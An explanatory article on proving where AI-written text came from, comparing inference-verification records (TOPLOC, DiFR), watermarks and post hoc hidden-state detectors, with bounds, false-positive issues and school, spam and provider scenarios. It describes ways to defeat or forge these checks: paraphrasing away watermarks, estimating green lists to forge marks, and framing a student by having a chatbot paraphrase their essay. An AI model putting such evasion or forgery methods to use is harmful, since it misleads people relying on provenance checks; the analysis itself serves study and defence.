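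The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values with those in the record. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. The verifier can't require an exact match, since different graphics cards round numbers differently. The record uses large values because they are less sensitive to rounding.

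Across different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size, below the limit of 38. When the verifier used a different model, at least 125 differed. The method also detected every altered prompt, including one with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, which changed at least 67 values.

Smaller changes can escape this test. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantization, in which a provider stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each hidden state *a* by a random matrix *P* that the provider and the verifier share. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few, such as 8 or 32. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state $\hat a$ and measures the distance between the results:

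$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so different hidden states usually have different projections. Activation-DiFR separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly using two output tokens. It also needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

### What does a matching record prove?

A match shows that the prompt, the text and the record are consistent with a computation by the claimed model, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could run a newspaper article through the model, store the resulting hidden states and pass the test, because the verifier would get the same states from it. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a record as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

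Ong and colleagues acknowledge a more practical version of this problem, in which a small model writes the answer and the large model only reads it to produce the record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains little by cheating this way, since it still has to run the large model. But they also say that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so the provider may still save something.

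The record also has to come from the provider. An investigator can compute hidden states for an anonymous essay, but needs a record from the time of writing to compare them with. The verifier also needs the original prompt and the exact tokens, so a copied paragraph or an edited answer may fail verification even if the model wrote it.

Token-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words as well. Many systems sample by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the provider stores the seed that generated the noise, the verifier can repeat the draw:

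$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. When both sides used the same model and settings, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Rounding caused the mismatches. For each mismatch, the verifier measures how far the provider's token fell short of the winning total.

Aaronson's watermark uses a rule mathematically equivalent to Token-DiFR's, but it computes the random numbers from a key and the preceding words. Token-DiFR takes them from a seed for each request, so the verifier needs that seed, the prompt and the model. When the seed was wrong, the mismatch was easy to detect after 100 to 500 tokens. The newspaper article should also fail the check, because its author didn't use the provider's random numbers to choose words.

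The methods differ in what they leave behind and in what a tester needs besides the text.

| Method | What someone plants or stores | Mark in the text? | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering signature | Plants a vector's influence | Yes | The model, and the vector or a trained classifier |
| SLAM | Plants a preference for certain constructions | Yes | The model and the chosen directions |
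| SAEMark | Plants a pattern in the choice of sentences | Yes | The key, and the smaller model with its autoencoder |
| Watermarking of Experts | Plants a preference for green words in the weights | Yes | The seed, and the marked and unmarked models |
| TOPLOC | Stores a hash of hidden states | No | The record, the prompt and the model |
| Activation-DiFR | Stores random projections of hidden states | No | The record, the random matrix, the prompt and the model |
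| Token-DiFR | Stores the sampling seed | Only for someone with that seed | The seed, the prompt and the model |

TOPLOC and both versions of DiFR require the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude. The developer could use these methods to check its own service, but its customers couldn't.

### Linking a record to a mark

*Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) combines a record with a planted mark to show which internal path a model took to its answer. Belay built two small models for an arithmetic task and forced each computation through one of 16 possible internal states. He then ran every problem twice, replacing the state in the second run with another that leads to the same answer. In one example, states 4 and 12 both gave the answer 5.

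A trusted program recorded the state in a cryptographically protected receipt. After a verifier checked the receipt, the system used the state to choose which words to favour in a short report about the answer. The reports from the two runs in each pair gave the same numbers in slightly different wording, and the detector used the wording to identify the state. With each of the two models, it identified the state correctly for both runs in all 128 pairs of a public test and all 128 pairs of a sealed test.

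The reports followed a fixed template with six variable words per sentence, which is far from ordinary writing. Belay also trained models on the same task without forcing them through known states. These models learned to give the right answers, but when he examined one with linear probes, he found no suitable internal state to record or carry into the text.

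## How do the two approaches compare on the same tasks?

Few researchers have run a watermark detector and a hidden-state detector on the same texts. The closest comparison is in *LLM Self-Recognition*, which tests the robustness of both the 2023 green-list watermark and the steering signature, a vector that the system adds to the hidden states while generating text.

### A steering signature against a green list

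Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B each wrote marked continuations of *Guardian* articles published between November 2025 and January 2026, starting from the first six words. They also wrote marked answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each detector had to separate the marked texts from human ones. The researchers then repeated the test after Dipper, the paraphrasing model, had changed many of the words in the marked texts and moderately reordered them.

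Paraphrasing lowered the green list's F1 scores more than the signature's. The difference was clearest on the news articles, where the signature's scores stayed largely stable.

In a second version of the test, Dipper paraphrased the human texts as well. The green list's accuracy hardly changed, because a paraphraser without the key can pick green tokens only by chance. The signature's accuracy fell because its detector flagged some paraphrased human texts as marked. The detector had probably learned some general traces of machine writing along with the planted vector, and Dipper leaves such traces in whatever it rewrites. When te Lintelo and colleagues paraphrased unmarked texts in the same way, their watermark test flagged at most 1.1% of them, close to its 1% target.

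The test is weak evidence about the two approaches in general. Both methods plant a mark, so the test doesn't compare watermarking with post hoc tracing. It compared the signature with only one design, from 2023, although a fixed green list has survived Dipper better in other tests. The signature's detector was also trained on labelled examples, which a green-list detector doesn't need. An F1 score combines missed texts and false alarms at a single threshold, so it can't show which method would catch more texts at a strict false positive rate.

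### Tests that include post hoc detectors

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) attacked several kinds of detector by paraphrasing news texts, most of them about 300 tokens long. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate for a green-list watermark fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round of paraphrasing with Dipper, and to 54.6% after one round with a chat version of Llama 2. Five rounds with Dipper brought it below 20%. The detection rate for a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's text fell only from 100% to about 92%. The classifier still caught 80% of texts when the attacker made ten paraphrases of each and kept the one with the lowest score.

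The classifier had an easier task than the watermark, which may be why it looks more robust. Its texts came from GPT-2 Medium, and a 222-million-parameter model paraphrased them one sentence at a time. Dipper has 11 billion parameters and rewrites whole passages. Sadasivan and colleagues also suspect that the trained detectors' training data included the human articles. DetectGPT, a post hoc method that needs no training on labelled texts, did much worse under the same light paraphrasing, with its AUROC falling from 0.965 to 0.598.

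*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by applying both a keyed test and a general detector to text from OPT-1.3B. The keyed test is preferable when the tester knows the watermarking rule. It performs worse when the rule doesn't match or the text has no watermark, and the general detector is more useful in those cases. Which approach ranks higher therefore depends mostly on what the tester knows and whether the text is watermarked.

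### Where the false positive rate comes from

If the developer draws the key at random, each distinct window in any text that a person wrote without knowing the key has the same chance γ of making the next token green. The developer can therefore calculate how often such a text would pass the threshold without knowing anything about how people write. *TextSeal* reports that its watermark's measured false positive rates agreed well with the calculated ones on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

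A probe on hidden states involves no random key, and it gives the same text the same score every time. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts that lie beyond the threshold, which depends on whose texts the developer collected. *RepreGuard* sets its threshold θ on its training texts with this rule:

$$\theta = \arg\max_{\theta'}\,\bigl[\text{detection rate}(\theta') + 1 - \text{false positive rate}(\theta')\bigr]$$

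Under the rule, a false accusation counts as no worse than a missed machine text. The rule would therefore rank a threshold that catches 95% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones above one that catches 88% and flags 0.1%.

A developer can choose a stricter threshold. Under Steer-to-Detect's guarantee, however, they would need about 1.8 million human-written texts to be 95% sure that the true false-positive rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

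A probe may also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, which a watermark test is less likely to do. Suppose 10,000 students each write two essays without AI. A watermark test with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100 of the first essays, and about one of those students gets a second flag, provided the two essays don't share many phrases. A probe with the same false positive rate may flag the same 100 students both times if its errors come from their unusually formal style. A teacher would feel twice as sure after two flags, although the second adds almost no evidence.

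However, the calculated rate only concerns whether a text has a watermark, which is a narrower question than whether AI wrote it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a watermark's p-value measures how probable the evidence would be if the text had no watermark. That assumption is true of essays from unmarked models as well as essays written by people.

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) combines watermark detectors with post hoc ones, such as Binoculars and a RoBERTa classifier, to catch more texts with weak watermarks. The watermark key is unrelated to a person's writing style, so the two tests' false positives are independent. If each test has a false positive rate of 1%, requiring both to flag a text lowers the rate to 1 in 10,000 but misses more machine text. Accepting a flag from either test raises the rate to almost 2%, and that figure is only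 as reliable as the post hoc detector's measured rate.

### A limit on post hoc detection

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can separate two sources of text well if the sources are too similar. They measure the difference by total variation distance, TV. If *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) are the probabilities that the machine and people write text *x*, then

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|$$

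The total variation distance between a language model's text and human text is 0 if the model and human writers produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. With a distance of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

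Adding up this limit over all false positive rates gives a limit on the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \text{TV},\,1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, which is poor. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how similar the sources are, which nobody can measure exactly for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models come closer to human writing. They found that the distance shrank as models grew, both in artificial languages simple enough to calculate it exactly and in estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes. But those models learned only to predict text. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, which can give them a recognisable style, so a more capable chatbot isn't necessarily closer to human writing. The low detection rates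 for GPT-5.4 are consistent with the argument, but they come from a small test of particular detectors and can't show that the best possible detector would fail.

#### More text raises the limit

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance between human and model writing in single texts becomes large in collections of texts. Suppose that people describing the weather choose "grey" and "overcast" equally often, while a model chooses "grey" 70% of the time and "overcast" 30%. The distance is 0.2, and guessing from one word gives an AUROC of 0.6. Over 100 independent choices, the model writes "grey" about 70 times and a person about 50, so counting the word gives an AUROC of about 0.998.

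For *n* independent texts from one source, the distance approaches 1 exponentially:

$$\text{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

Here *I* is the Chernoff information, a measure of how much each text helps to separate the sources, and *o*(*n*) stands for terms that become unimportant as *n* grows. Chakraborty and colleagues also give a formula for how many texts the best detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε when single texts differ by a distance of δ. Apart from a constant factor, it is

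$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Halving the distance δ quadruples the number of texts needed, just as halving the surplus of green tokens quadruples the length of text needed to detect a watermark. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.99, the formula gives about 115 texts before multiplying by the constant.

The reply is correct that detection need not become impossible while some difference remains between human and model text. But this is less useful to a teacher with one essay than to a platform with a year of someone's posts. The best possible detector would also need to know the probability distributions of both human and model text, which no real detector does. If a person's style is closer to the model's than to the average writer's, having more of that person's text makes a wrong verdict more certain.

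#### Why a secret key avoids the limit

Now suppose the model copies people perfectly, writing each of the two words half the time. The distance is 0, so no post hoc detector can beat guessing, however much text it gets. But if the system chooses the words by Aaronson's rule with a fresh keyed number each time, someone who has the key can work out every choice in advance. A person has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of matching 20 of those choices in a row.

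The theorem still holds, but it now applies to $M_k$, the machine distribution under that particular key, instead of *M*. The distance between $M_k$ and *H* over those 20 choices is $1 - 2^{-20}$, even though $M_k$ averaged over all keys equals *H*. The limit can therefore be close to 1 for a watermarked model, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge.

The key helps detection only when the model has several plausible next tokens to choose from. Paraphrasing with an unwatermarked model also makes the text's distribution less dependent on the key. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) notes that the impossibility results for the two approaches rest on different assumptions. The limit on post hoc detection depends on how closely a model's text resembles human writing, while the proof against strong watermarks by Zhang and colleagues assumes an attacker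 who can keep rewriting the text.

### The two approaches side by side

The table compares watermarks that alter token choices with detectors that look in hidden states for traces nobody planted. The figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of size.

| | Token watermark | Post hoc detector using hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when the text is written | The developer has to switch the watermark on | None |
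| Access needed to test a text | The key and the tokenizer, or the developer's detector | An open model to process the text, and labelled examples |
| False positive rate | Follows from the random key, if the test corrects for repeats and the writer didn't know the key | Measured on human texts, and valid for similar ones |
| Short or predictable text | Weak, with no signal where the next token is certain | Usually weaker on short text, though a probe separated one-sentence summaries in a narrow test |
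| Edits | Scattered edits weaken the mark; paraphrase may remove most of it, and translation nearly all | Paraphrase did limited damage in one test, but polishing cut detection from 97% to 24% |
| Unknown models | Finds nothing without the right key | Often works, but less well on some newer models |
| Forgery | Possible after studying marked text, or by changing a few words in a genuine answer | Possible by having any chatbot rewrite a human text |
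| Computing cost | Under 1% more time per token in Google's test; cheap to detect | Nothing during writing; a pass through a language model for each test |
| Effect on the text | Some loss with a green list; little or none per answer without distortion, but less variety | None |

To forge watermarked text, Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked OPT-1.3B model a million times, estimated the green lists that follow 181 common English words, and built a tool that suggests green words to a human writer. The resulting texts lowered the detector's AUROC from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means that they almost always scored as more heavily watermarked than the model's own output. The attack was unusually easy because the watermark's seed depended on a single token. Fooling post hoc detectors took less work. They only had to find a human passage that the detector already mistook for AI text and put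 it in front of other human texts.

Pang and colleagues call watermarking and tracing a text's origin after the fact complementary, and the table supports that. How much each helps depends heavily on the situation.

### An essay from a watermarked chatbot

Suppose a student hands in a 1,000-token essay that a watermarked chatbot wrote, and the school can use the developer's detector. This is close to the best case for a watermark. If 70% of the tokens are green, with γ = 0.5 and a seed window of four, the z-score is 12.6, which leaves no reasonable doubt that a mark is present. If the student replaces a quarter of the words at random, the z-score falls to about 3.0, which unmarked text would reach about once in 700 tests. That is enough evidence to justify talking to the student, but much too weak for searching through thousands of essays.

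Having another model rewrite the whole essay would defeat the watermark test with less effort than swapping words. The school could then run a post hoc detector, which might still flag the essay because the rewriting model leaves its own traces. However, the detector's reported false positive rate probably wasn't measured on essays by students of that age, on that subject, some of them writing in a second language. A high score can justify asking for drafts, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a penalty.

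Without access to the developer's detector, the school can't reliably tell whether a chatbot watermarks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a published probe that tries to detect a watermark without the key. The probe has the model copy a given context, then measures whether that context affects what the model writes next. It detects the standard version of SynthID-Text. But SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token whose context has occurred before, and a developer can make the system include the prompt when it checks for repeats. The copied context then counts as a repeat, so the next token gets no mark, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

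The probe found no sign of a watermark in Claude's text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* shows that a mark could exist and escape this probe, though it doesn't establish that Claude's system uses such a mark. A teacher or student who runs a similar test and finds nothing can't conclude anything from that result.

### Spam from an open-weight model

Suppose someone runs an open-weight model at home and posts fake restaurant reviews. The sampling code adds no watermark, so a detector has no key to test for. Even if the model's developer had built a mark into the weights, as te Lintelo and colleagues did, a short review would often carry too little of it to detect, and paraphrasing would weaken it further. Their paraphrases kept most of the meaning, so a spammer could paraphrase the reviews and lose little. A spammer could also choose another model.

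This leaves post hoc detection. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues is useful here because it uses the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. Suppose a detector catches only 30% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If an account has posted 20 reviews, the platform can require at least three flags. An account that posts only machine-written reviews would reach three flags about 96% of the time. A human account would reach three about once in 1,000 times, if its flags were independent.

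The detector's errors on reviews by the same person won't be fully independent. Someone who writes like a press release may trigger it repeatedly, so the platform should measure the false-positive rate on whole human accounts rather than calculate it from single reviews. A spammer can also spread the reviews over 20 accounts, leaving one text per account and removing most of the advantage of combining an account's reviews.

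The platform can hide the reviews without knowing which model wrote them. Wrongly hiding one review does less harm than wrongly accusing someone of cheating, so a tuned error rate is easier to accept here.

### A provider checking its own logs

If a newspaper asks a company whether its chatbot wrote a defamatory article, the company can use its key to test the article for the chatbot's watermark. If it keeps records of the chatbot's conversations, it can also search them for a similar text.

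Searching stored answers also works on unmarked text, and it withstood one paraphrase better than the green list watermark did. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, a search by meaning found almost all of 1,000 stored texts after Dipper paraphrased them once, but fewer than about 60% after five rounds.

The same tolerance for paraphrase allows a simple forgery. Someone can incriminate a student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay. The system stores its paraphrase, and a later search finds that the essay closely resembles something the chatbot wrote. The forgery worked every time in the experiment, even though the database was private.

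A watermark test would help expose the trick, because the student chose the original words without using the watermark key. A full record of the conversation would also help, because it would show the essay in the user's request before the chatbot's answer. The company therefore has good reason to check both the request and the answer before it reports a match.

If the article is an exact copy, the company can also repeat the computation with the stored prompt and sampling seed, as Token-DiFR does. An edited copy would fail that check, so the company would have to rely on the watermark and the similarity search. A probe on hidden states adds little when such records exist. It is more useful for text that the model wrote before the company introduced its watermark, or text whose logs the company has deleted.

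Keeping every conversation for this purpose seriously intrudes on users' privacy, and most users will never be involved in a dispute. Puccetti expects logs to become more common in education, through self-contained AI systems whose records tutors can read. A school that provides such a system can see how a student used it without having to infer it from the finished essay. But the log covers only that system, so it won't show whether a student used another chatbot.
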